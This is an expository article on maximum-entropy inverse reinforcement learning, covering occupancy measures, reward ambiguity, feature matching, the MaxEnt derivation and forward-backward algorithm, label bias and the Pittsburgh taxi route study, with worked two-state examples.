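# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the recovery of rewards from occupancy measures

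## Background: rewards, occupancy measures and the first methods (2000 to 2007)

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. An observer who already understands the environment watches a demonstrator act in it and looks for a reward function, a numerical score for each situation or action, that would explain the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

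Maximum-entropy IRL dates from 2008 and assumes that behaviour with higher reward is exponentially more likely. It infers the reward from the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which records how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. A handful of papers published between 2000 and 2007 introduced much of the method's vocabulary and identified the ambiguities it addresses.

People usually infer a reward because demonstrating a task is much easier than specifying its reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane position and the inconvenience of changing lanes. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could write down the weights. Engineers in that position tend to adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.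 Inferring rewards also has a scientific use in modelling behaviour, and course slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and songbird vocalisation as examples. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) argues for inferring the reward rather than copying the behaviour, because a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while the reward still applies. This argument holds only if the observer recovers the right reward, which is difficult.

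### Markov decision processes

The environment in nearly all of this work is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution μ₀ over starting states, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 1/2 a reward three steps away is worth an eighth of the same reward now.

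A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expected sum when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state, and every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy.

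Real demonstrators' choices are rarely so consistent, and entropy measures how random they are. The entropy of a distribution p is −Σ p ln p. A choice made with certainty has entropy zero. An even choice between two actions has entropy ln 2, about 0.69, and a choice weighted three to one has entropy of about 0.56.

Arora and Doshi define the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains a demonstrator's behavior. The observer has the MDP without its reward, and either the demonstrator's policy or a finite set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Early papers disagreed mostly about what "best explains" should mean.

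### The occupancy measure

A policy is a list of conditional probabilities: what the agent would do if it were in a given state. The occupancy measure folds in how often the agent gets there. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define it as

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ],

where 1{…} equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to one. Older papers often leave it out, so their figures are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With the factor in place the occupancy measure is a probability distribution, and it has a concrete reading: if the process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, d(s, a) is the probability that the last thing the agent did was take action a in state s.

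An arbitrary table of non-negative numbers will not do as an occupancy measure, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or came from somewhere. For every state s,

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The left side is the total weight on s. On the right, the first term is the weight from starting in s and the second is the weight from arriving there later, one step of discounting after some earlier pair. These equations are the Bellman flow constraints.

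Expected reward has a simple form in these terms. The sum over time in the definition of value becomes a sum over pairs:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σ d(s, a) r(s, a).

The right side is linear in d. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function of states and actions, and finding an optimal policy is a linear programme, that is, the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. Every linear programme has a second linear programme, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual has a variable v(s) for each state. It minimises (1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s) v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) for every state and action, and its solution is the optimal value function.

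What makes the occupancy measure useful for inference is that the observer can go back from it to the policy. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that every d satisfying the flow constraints belongs to some policy, and that dividing by the state total recovers it:

π(a|s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′.

If a non-negative d satisfies the constraints and π is defined by this ratio, then the state totals of d solve a system of linear equations, one for each state. The system has exactly one solution because γ is below one. The state totals of π's occupancy measure solve the same system, so the two sets of totals agree. Multiplying each total by π(a|s) shows that the full tables agree as well.

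*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) states the result as a one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures, and later work usually cites it that way. The correspondence fails at states the demonstrator never visits, which matters in practice. The ratio there is zero divided by zero, so the occupancy measure carries no information about what the demonstrator would have done. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) states for the general case that the recovered policy is unique only up to a set of states that the agent almost surely never reaches.

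### A two-state example

The smallest interesting case has two states, L and R, and two actions, "stay", which keeps the agent in its current state, and "move", which takes it to the other. The discount factor is 1/2 and the agent starts in L. The reward is 0 in L and ln 9 (about 2.20) in R, whichever action the agent takes. From either state, the demonstrator picks the action that leads to R with probability 3/4.

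Because the probability of heading for R is the same everywhere, the flow constraint for R is easy to solve. The agent never starts in R, so the total weight on R is half of 3/4 of all the weight there is, which makes 3/8. That leaves 5/8 for L. Splitting each total according to the policy gives the occupancy measure:

| State | Action | Leads to | Probability of the action | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
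| L | stay | L | 1/4 | 5/32 |
| L | move | R | 3/4 | 15/32 |
| R | stay | R | 3/4 | 9/32 |
| R | move | L | 1/4 | 3/32 |

Dividing 15/32 by the L total of 20/32 reverses the calculation and gives 3/4, as it should. The expected discounted reward is 2 × (12/32) × ln 9, about 1.65. An agent that moved to R at once and stayed there would collect ln 9, so the demonstrator's lapses reduce its reward by a quarter.

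The set of all occupancy measures for this environment is a triangle. Each measure consists of four numbers, and two flow constraints make the set two-dimensional. The corners correspond to the three things a deterministic agent can do from L: stay there for ever, move to R and stay, or alternate between the two. The demonstrator's occupancy measure is strictly inside the triangle, as is that of any agent that gives every action some probability.

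The triangle also shows what the occupancy measure leaves out. A second agent could roll a 32-sided die once, before it starts. On 5 of the faces it stays in L for ever, on 18 it moves to R and stays, and on the remaining 9 it shuttles. Averaging the three corners with those weights gives 5/32, 15/32, 9/32 and 3/32, which is exactly the demonstrator's table. Yet this agent produces only three paths, whereas the demonstrator can produce any path that begins in L. Syed and colleagues proved that for every such mixture there is a memoryless policy that earns the same reward. Laroche and colleagues extended the equivalence to policies with any kind of memory within an episode, provided that the occupancy measure satisfies a mild finiteness condition, which discounting guarantees. They also stress that the distributions over paths can differ. This difference is irrelevant for rewards attached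 to single steps, but an observer who sees only the occupancy measure loses information about how the agent decides.

### Ng and Russell and the zero reward

Stuart Russell noticed in 1998 that the inverse problem has no unique answer, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first full treatment for MDPs, characterising all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal.

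In their basic setting the reward depends only on the state. The agent then collects the same immediate reward whatever it does, and its choice matters only through where it goes next. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state, its action leads to at least as much expected value as any other action would. Written with matrices, the condition is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

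Here R is the vector of rewards, P_a holds the transition probabilities when the agent always takes action a, and P_π holds those under the observed policy. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the vector of state values, since values satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so the condition compares next-state values. As Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the rewards consistent with an observed policy are therefore the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, which the observer can compute from the environment and the policy alone.

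The condition has too many solutions. Suppose an agent in the two-state environment always moves to R and stays there. Its values are 2r(R) in R and r(L) + r(R) in L, so the condition reduces to r(R) ≥ r(L). Even complete knowledge of an optimal agent's behavior gives only this one inequality. A reward of ln 9 in R satisfies it, and so does a reward of a million. Zero reward everywhere also satisfies it, because every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as the key issue for all of their algorithms.

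Amin and Singh later sorted the causes of this ambiguity into three. First, a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. Second, they prove that adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change how an optimal agent behaves in any environment. Third, the observed behaviour is sometimes optimal under two substantively different rewards. For example, a commuter who always takes the short road may want to arrive early or may dislike the traffic on the long one. Amin and Singh regard the first two causes as superficial and the third as one that observation in further environments can resolve.

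That seems right for an agent that never errs, since the difference between a reward of 2.2 in R and one of 22 is then only a choice of units. But if the agent errs one time in four, the size of the reward may be related to how often it errs, and treating size as a choice of units discards that information. Worse, the condition gives the wrong answer for the demonstrator in the running example, whose policy uses both actions in both states. Such a policy can be optimal only if the actions are exactly tied, which requires r(L) = r(R). An observer who applied the 2000 theorem to the demonstrator's exact policy would therefore conclude that it is indifferent between the two states.

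Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for choosing one reward from the many. These favour rewards under which the observed policy stands out most clearly from its alternatives. In the simplest version, the observer maximises the difference in value between the demonstrated action and the next best one, summed over all states. That sum could grow without limit. Course slides from Brown University (2024) list two remedies, a cap on the size of the rewards and a penalty on their absolute values. The penalty is weighted by a number λ and encourages rewards that are zero in most states. The result is again a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly.

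The two-state environment shows how much the answer depends on the repairs. For the agent that always heads for R, the sum of the differences is r(R) − r(L), and the penalty subtracts λ(|r(R)| + |r(L)|). With λ below one, the programme pushes the rewards to the cap, positive in R and negative in L. With λ above one, the best choice is the degenerate reward, zero in both states. The agent's behaviour gives no evidence about which λ is right.

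The paper's remaining algorithms handle infinite state spaces, with the reward written as a linear combination of known functions, and the realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. Brown University's slides fairly describe the trajectory method as "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by aiming instead to train an apprentice to perform as well as the demonstrator, which can be done without knowing the reward.

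They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k numbers between 0 and 1 describing the state and w is an unknown vector of weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. In the driving case a feature might indicate whether the car has just collided, or whether it is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of the features along its paths:

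μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ].

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). If an apprentice's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the difference in value by the length of w times ε, and hence by ε. The bound holds for every admissible w, so the true w can remain unknown. The demonstrator does not have to be optimal either. If the true reward is only approximately linear in the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest approximation error.

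The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy collected so far by the widest margin, solves the MDP for an optimal policy under those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when the widest margin falls below ε. Then some mixture of the collected policies, which picks one policy at random at the start of each run, has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. A simpler variant replaces the search for the widest margin with a geometric projection. Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after O(k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε))) rounds, regardless of the number of states.

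On the two-state example, the algorithm finishes almost at once. Let the single feature indicate being in R, so the demonstrator's feature expectation is 2 × 3/8 = 3/4. Begin with the policy that stays in L, which scores 0. The demonstrator beats it by most when the weight on R is +1, and the optimal policy for that weight goes to R and stays, scoring 1. Any positive weight now favours the second policy over the demonstrator, and any negative weight favours the first. The best remaining weight is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops. The apprentice chooses between the two policies at the start, taking the one that goes to R with probability 3/4. It earns (3/4) ln 9, the same as the demonstrator, although the last "inferred" reward is zero. Abbeel and Ng wrote that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly", and their guarantee depends only on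 matching features.

Their experiments support the performance claim. The gridworlds had 128 by 128 cells, with 64 square regions as features, a few of them rewarding, and each move had a 30% chance of going astray. The method came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few sampled trajectories, while copying the demonstrator's action in each state it had visited took far more. Their theoretical bound on the number of trajectories is much higher than the number the method needed in these experiments. With 64 features and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories for coming within a tenth of the largest possible value with 95% confidence.

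In the driving test, one author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" (avoid collisions, keep to the right) and "nasty" (hit as many cars as possible). After 30 rounds, one policy was chosen by inspection for each style, and all five styles were recognisable. The weights made rough sense, although the theory gives no guarantee about them. For the nice driver, collisions had a weight of −0.077 and the right lane had +0.032, the highest of the lanes. For the nasty driver, collisions had a weight of +0.234. But the nasty driver's weights also included a penalty of −0.110 for leaving the road on the left, which is not part of that style's description. The penalty may be a by-product of the goal of hitting cars, since there are perhaps none to hit off the road. The experiment had no true reward against which to check this explanation.

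Abbeel and Ng suggested at the end of their paper working directly with the rates at which a policy visits states and actions. Four years later, Syed and colleagues did essentially that, using these rates (the occupancy measure) as the variable of a linear programme. Their method ran up to two orders of magnitude faster than the earlier algorithm they compared it with, and it returned a single memoryless policy instead of a random choice among several policies.

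### Margins and probabilities

Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich proposed maximum-margin planning in 2006. As Oh describes it for students in *Maximum Margin Planning Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the training data are a series of planning problems, each with its own environment and features, a desired path or policy, and a loss function that scores deviations from it. The method looks for one set of weights under which the desired behaviour beats every alternative, with a wider margin over worse alternatives. Syed and colleagues note that the method assumes the demonstrator's policy is not very different from the optimal one. Our two-state demonstrator does not fit that assumption well. It lies inside the triangle, and a linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, so no reward makes its behaviour strictly best. The method can tolerate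 such violations by penalising them, but it does not explain why they occur.

Bayesian IRL includes a model of the demonstrator's errors. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir combined a prior over reward functions with the demonstrator's actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. They assumed that the probability of an action grows exponentially with α times its optimal action value, where α expresses how reliable the demonstrator is. In the two-state environment, if the reward is fixed at 0 in L and at some positive x in R, heading for R is better than heading for L by x/2 from either state. Odds of three to one in favour of R then give the estimate αx/2 = ln 3. If the observer assumes that α is 1, the estimate of x is ln 9, the true reward, and if the observer assumes that α is 2, it is half that. A model of error therefore recovers the size of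 the reward, which the optimality condition could not, but only relative to an assumed level of reliability. The prior determines the relative probabilities of rewards that the behaviour does not distinguish.

### Two open ambiguities

The methods available by 2007 still left many rewards that fitted the same policy. The margin methods chose among them by a rule of thumb, and the Bayesian method assigned them probabilities. The exact extent of the ambiguity remained unknown for some time, until Cao and colleagues described precisely which rewards lead to a given policy when the agent's objective includes an entropy term. The ambiguity was still a problem in 2026, when Kim and colleagues had to add conditions to keep a solver from returning a constant reward.

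The other ambiguity is in the demonstrator's behaviour. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the feature expectations are the occupancy measure up to scale, and matching them fixes the policy in every state the demonstrator visits. With fewer features, matching them does not fix the policy. Ho and Ermon attribute the failure of such methods to imitate a demonstrator to the narrow class of rewards they consider, because a policy can do as well as the demonstrator on every reward in that class without acting like the demonstrator.

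In the two-state environment, let p be the probability of moving from L to R and q the probability of staying in R. The flow constraint implies that a policy matches the demonstrator's time in R whenever 5p + 3q = 6. The demonstrator's policy, p = q = 3/4, satisfies this equation, but so do a policy that always moves to R and then leaves it two times out of three (p = 1, q = 1/3) and one that moves from L to R three times in five and never leaves R (p = 3/5, q = 1). All three earn the same under any reward for being in R, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not distinguish between them, even though they give very different probabilities that an agent last seen in R will stay there. In 2008 *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed choosing the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among all those that match the features.

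## The maximum-entropy distribution over paths (2008)

In 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that when known averages leave many probability distributions possible, one should pick the distribution with the highest entropy. Any other choice builds in a preference that the averages do not support. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brian Ziebart, Andrew Maas, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey of Carnegie Mellon University applied this rule to whole paths.

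A shortened version of the two-state environment shows the effect. The agent starts in L, makes two choices and stops, so it can follow four paths. There is no discounting. The demonstrator heads for R with probability 3/4 at each choice, so it visits R 3/2 times on average. All three distributions below have that average.

| Path | Visits to R | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Highest entropy |
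|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L, L | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 |
| L, L, R | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| L, R, L | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| L, R, R | 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 9/16 |
| Entropy | | 0.56 | 1.04 | 1.12 |

Distribution 1 describes an agent that decides once, at the start, whether to spend both steps in R, and distribution 2 describes one that never spends both steps in L. An average of 3/2 is not evidence for either behavior. The last column has the highest entropy among distributions with this average, and in this example it is also the demonstrator's true distribution over paths.

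### From entropy to reward weights

Suppose for now that actions have certain outcomes. Let f(ζ) be the list of feature totals along a path ζ, and let f̃ be the average of those totals over the demonstrated paths. The problem is to choose path probabilities P(ζ) that maximise

−Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard tool for maximising under constraints is to attach an unknown number, a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint and add the results to the objective. With a multiplier for every feature, collected in a vector θ, and one more, λ, for the total probability, the expression becomes

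−Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) + θ · (Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ (Σ P(ζ) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to the probability of each single path is zero:

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f(ζ) + λ = 0.

Solving for P(ζ), and choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(ζ)).

Entropy is strictly concave, so no other distribution does as well. The normalising sum Z(θ) is called the partition function.

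The earlier methods also wrote a path's reward as a weighted sum of features along the path, like θ · f(ζ), so the multipliers can serve as reward weights. Two paths with equal reward are equally probable, and an extra ln 2 of reward makes a path twice as probable. In the example, the four paths have weights 1, e^θ, e^θ and e^(2θ), so the average number of visits to R is 2e^θ/(1 + e^θ). Setting this to 3/2 gives θ = ln 3, about 1.10.

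Nothing in the derivation refers to a reward or a goal. Mathematically, θ is the rate at which the highest attainable entropy would fall if the observer required slightly more visits to R, here ln 3 per visit. Interpreting θ as a preference requires the further assumption, which *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes at the outset, that the agent is trying to optimise some linear function of the features. The derivation also yields a single vector of weights. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, the derivation by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) produces a distribution over paths, like the original, although they introduce the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions.

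The formula causes problems in two cases. If the demonstrator always goes to R and stays there, the average is 2, which 2e^θ/(1 + e^θ) approaches only as θ grows without limit, so no finite θ fits perfectly consistent behaviour. The second case is paths of unlimited length. On a road network where a driver can circle indefinitely before arriving, Z(θ) can be infinite even if every segment has a negative reward. For instance, if the number of possible routes doubles with each added segment, the sum diverges when the penalty per segment is below ln 2.

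### The same answer from maximum likelihood

An observer can also begin by assuming the exponential form, and then look for the weights that make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. Since ln P(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) − ln Z(θ), the average log probability of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − ln Z(θ).

Differentiating ln Z(θ) brings down a factor of f(ζ) in each term of the sum, which turns it into the model's own expected feature totals. The gradient is therefore

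∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

or observed minus expected feature counts. It is zero exactly when the features match, so the most likely weights are also the ones that maximise entropy under the constraints. The function L is concave, which rules out false summits, and following the gradient uphill leads to the best value.

In the example, a search might start from θ = 0, where the four paths are equally probable and visit R once on average. The gradient is 3/2 − 1 = 1/2, so the weight on R should rise until it reaches ln 3. There the average log probability is −1.12, the negative of the entropy in the table. The two problems always have the same optimal value, apart from the sign.

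L(θ) depends on the demonstrations only through f̃, so all demonstrators with the same average feature totals receive the same weights, even if they otherwise behave differently.

With finitely many demonstrations, f̃ is only an estimate. If the features are bounded, the bound on its error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Dudík and Schapire showed in 2006 that allowing slack in the matching constraints amounts to penalizing the absolute sizes of the weights. This penalty also keeps the weight finite for the demonstrator that always goes to R.

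### The forward-backward algorithm

Listing every path to compute the expected counts soon becomes impractical, since two actions and 20 steps already give more than a million paths. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead computes the counts with two passes over the states, one backwards in time and one forwards.

The backward pass computes, for each state, the total weight of all the ways to continue from it. At the end of a path this is just the exponential of the final state's reward, which is 1 for a taxi that has reached its destination and incurs no further cost. One step earlier, the weight of taking action a in state s is

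Z(s, a) = e^(r(s)) Σ P(s′|s, a) Z(s′),

with the sum over next states s′, and the weight of the state is the sum of Z(s, a) over its actions. With θ = ln 3 in the example, the final weights are 1 for L and 3 for R. After one step back they are 4 for L and 12 for R. One more step back gives 16 for L, the starting state, which agrees with adding up the four path weights 1, 3, 3 and 9.

Local action probabilities are ratios of these weights: P(a|s) = Z(s, a)/Z(s). At the first choice, heading for R has weight 12 out of 16, so its probability is 3/4. The weights include every path that could follow each action, so the whole future influences each choice.

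The forward pass then starts from the initial distribution over states and applies the action probabilities one step at a time:

D_{t+1}(s′) = Σ D_t(s) P(a|s) P(s′|s, a),

where the sum runs over states s and actions a, and D_t(s) is the probability of being in s at time t. In the example the probability of being in R is 3/4 after each of the two steps. Adding over time gives the expected number of visits, here 3/2, and multiplying the visits to each state by its features gives the expected feature counts. The last step adjusts the weights in proportion to the difference between observed and expected counts, and the two passes begin again. In their experiments Ziebart and his co-authors used a multiplicative form of this adjustment, which tends to keep the weights small.

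The published version mistakenly swaps the source and destination states in its line for the forward pass. In the two-state example, that line puts the agent in R after one step with probability 1/4 instead of 3/4. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the algorithm from a manuscript updated in 2010, which has the states in the right order. They report that even the corrected algorithm computes the frequencies only approximately in general, which Ziebart confirmed to them. Their own algorithm is exact, keeps separate values for each time step and allows demonstrations of different lengths. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the longest demonstration.

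### Label bias

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method and a 2007 method by Neu and Szepesvári both assigned exponential probabilities to individual actions, based on the best path that begins with each action. This differs most visibly from the path model where routes branch unevenly.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of three equally good routes from A to B. At A, the driver chooses between route 3 and a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives each of the two roads out of A a probability of one half, because they are equally good, and then splits one of those halves between routes 1 and 2, which get one quarter each. On the return trip, the driver meets the junctions in a different order, so the action model's probabilities change even though the roads are the same.

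This effect is called label bias, a term from research on models that label the items of a sequence. The action model divides probability between routes only at the junction where they part, so a route through many junctions loses probability at each one. As a result, the best route can be less probable than a worse one. For example, if route 1 is better than the other two by ln 1.5, the action model gives it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and route 3 gets 40%, while the path model gives them 43% and 29%. If drivers really choose among whole routes, an observer who fits the action model to them would probably distort the reward to account for the lost probability.

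However, giving each route a probability of one third is not always the better prediction. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in the last fifty metres, most drivers would regard them as one route, so a probability of one half for route 3 seems about right. The path model gives extra probability to any region of the map with many near-duplicate routes. Which model better fits a given demonstrator is an empirical question.

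### The Pittsburgh taxi study

The authors tested the method on GPS data recorded over 12 weeks from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They fitted the positions to a map of the road network and split the data into about 13,000 trips wherever a driver had stopped. They dropped roughly 30% of these trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on 7,403.

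The environment was a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each possible transition at an intersection. Each trip's destination was a state with no further cost. The reward had 22 features, which recorded the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard right. The weights were assumed to be the same for every destination, so all trips could contribute to a single set. Training was restricted to a class of "reasonably good paths" to save time and limit driving in circles.

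Each model predicted the route of each test trip from its origin and destination. The simplest baseline chose the fastest route given the speed of each road, without learning from the drivers. Another baseline was maximum-margin planning. The comparison includes two predictions from the action model, its most probable route and the best-scoring route under its learned weights.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
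|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method's advantage is statistically significant on every measure. The advantage is small in the first two columns, at about one percentage point of distance and two points of trips over the best rival, and an untrained rule about speed already gets 72% of the distance right. The difference is larger in the last column, where a gap of 1.06 in average log probability means that the driver's actual route was typically almost three times as probable under the path model as under the action model. This is the comparison that bears on label bias, because it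 tests the whole distribution and not just its most probable route. It is unclear which trips it covers, since the paper's text refers to the training set but the table's caption refers to withheld paths.

Because the model assigns probabilities to routes, it can also be used to infer where a driver is going. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a destination after the driver has gone from A to B is proportional to its prior probability times Z(B to destination)/Z(A to destination). The ratio is small when the route so far is a poor way to reach that destination. In one example, a westward start made three eastern destinations improbable, while the relative probability of the other two depended mostly on their priors. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, used the same data to predict a driver's next turn, route and destination.

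A later test on taxis in Porto had a very different result. Snoswell and colleagues trained their exact algorithm on about 13,500 trips over a network of similar size and tested it on about 5,800 others. It predicted routes better than always choosing the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than the shortest-path rule, by about a factor of ten in matched distance, and performed about as badly as a model with random weights. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this kind of result to approximate gradients. The reversed line in the forward pass may also have contributed, and so may the training set of possible paths, which the Pittsburgh study had restricted. The comparison does not separate these causes. The poor result applies to the 2008 algorithm for fitting the path model rather than to the model itself, since the exact algorithm fits the same model successfully.

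### What matching features guarantees

Because the expected feature totals match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies, so the apprentice gets the same expected reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. An extended abstract by three of the four authors, also called *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, states that the guarantee holds even when the exact reward is "unrecoverable (without ambiguity) from the available data".

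The guarantee is useful because it assumes little about how the demonstrator chooses. The agent that decides once, at the start, whether to spend both steps in R averages 3/2 visits, so the method returns ln 3 for it too. The apprentice spends both steps in R 9 times in 16, whereas this agent does so 3 times in 4. The apprentice is still guaranteed to collect the same average reward, even though the model is wrong about how the agent chooses.

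For the same reason, the guarantee is no evidence that the agent's reward was ln 3. Snoswell and colleagues write that the method leads to a unique set of reward parameters and so resolves the ambiguity of rewards. It does so in the sense that the procedure returns one answer, but the uniqueness comes from the entropy rule, and a demonstrator need not have had that rule's reward in mind. The parameters can also fail to be unique. If L and R each have their own feature and all paths have the same length, adding the same number to both weights changes the reward of every path equally and leaves the probabilities the same.

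In the discounted two-state environment of the previous section, the true reward is ln 9 (about 2.20) in R. If an observer fits the path model with discounted features and a long horizon, matching the demonstrator's discounted feature total of 3/4 requires a weight of about 3.59 on R, which is more than 60% too large. The error arises because discounting shrinks the reward of later steps, while the path entropy includes the randomness of every step in full. The apprentice's choices therefore become more random with time. It heads for R with probability 86% at the first step, 71% at the second, 61% at the third and eventually 50%. The larger weight makes R more likely at the early steps, which offsets the later ones, so the apprentice still earns (3/4) ln 9, the same as the demonstrator.

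Even for imitation, the guarantee covers only rewards built from the chosen features. If Pittsburgh's drivers also cared about traffic lights, which were not a feature, an apprentice that matched them on the chosen features could still do worse by their standards. The guarantee is also limited to the setting in which the demonstrations took place. The taxi test went beyond this by using weights learned from some trips to predict routes between other origins and destinations. The weights' success is some evidence that they captured a stable fact about the drivers, but weaker evidence that each weight was right, because errors in the weights of related features can cancel out in the predicted route.

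### When outcomes are random

So far a path has been something the agent can choose. If actions have uncertain outcomes, a path is partly a matter of luck, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has to separate the two. It imagines that chance settles in advance what every action would lead to. Given such a settled outcome o, the environment is deterministic and the exponential formula applies, with a partition function Z(θ, o). Averaging over the outcomes compatible with a path gives

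P(ζ) = Σ P(o) exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ, o).

This sum is generally too large to compute. The authors therefore assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for all outcomes, which yields the approximation

P(ζ) ≈ (exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)) · Π P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t),

where Π multiplies the transition probabilities along the path.

A single bet shows how much these steps can matter. An agent may take a sure reward of zero or bet on a fair coin, gaining ln 3 if it wins and losing ln 3 if it loses. Both options have an average reward of zero, so an agent that judges them by average reward and cannot foresee the toss should bet half the time.

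| Path | No foresight | Average over outcomes | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Bet and win | 1/4 | 3/8 | 9/16 |
| Bet and lose | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

In the middle column the agent bets half the time but wins three bets out of four, as if it often knew how the coin would land. The approximation is worse, with the agent betting five times in eight and winning nine bets out of ten, even though the coin is fair. It assumes a constant partition function, which is badly wrong here because the true values are 4 if a bet would win and 4/3 if it would lose. An observer who relied on this model would credit the demonstrator's choices for wins that were due to luck. If the demonstrator bet half the time, the observer might also conclude that it disliked betting.

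Snoswell and colleagues derived the approximate formula without that assumption. Among the path distributions that match the features, they look for the one closest to the environment's own transition probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula is the exact solution to that problem. But this distribution can still depart from the coin's true odds, so the nine wins in ten remain. Gammelli and colleagues still give the 2008 formula for stochastic environments in their 2026 textbook.

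The same difficulty complicates the criticism that the original algorithm is inaccurate. Snoswell and colleagues give a counterexample in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The original algorithm predicts equal visits to all states whatever the reward, whereas the path model predicts more visits to states with higher rewards, so the algorithm computes the wrong gradient for the model. But any real agent would visit all states equally in this environment, since its actions have no effect.

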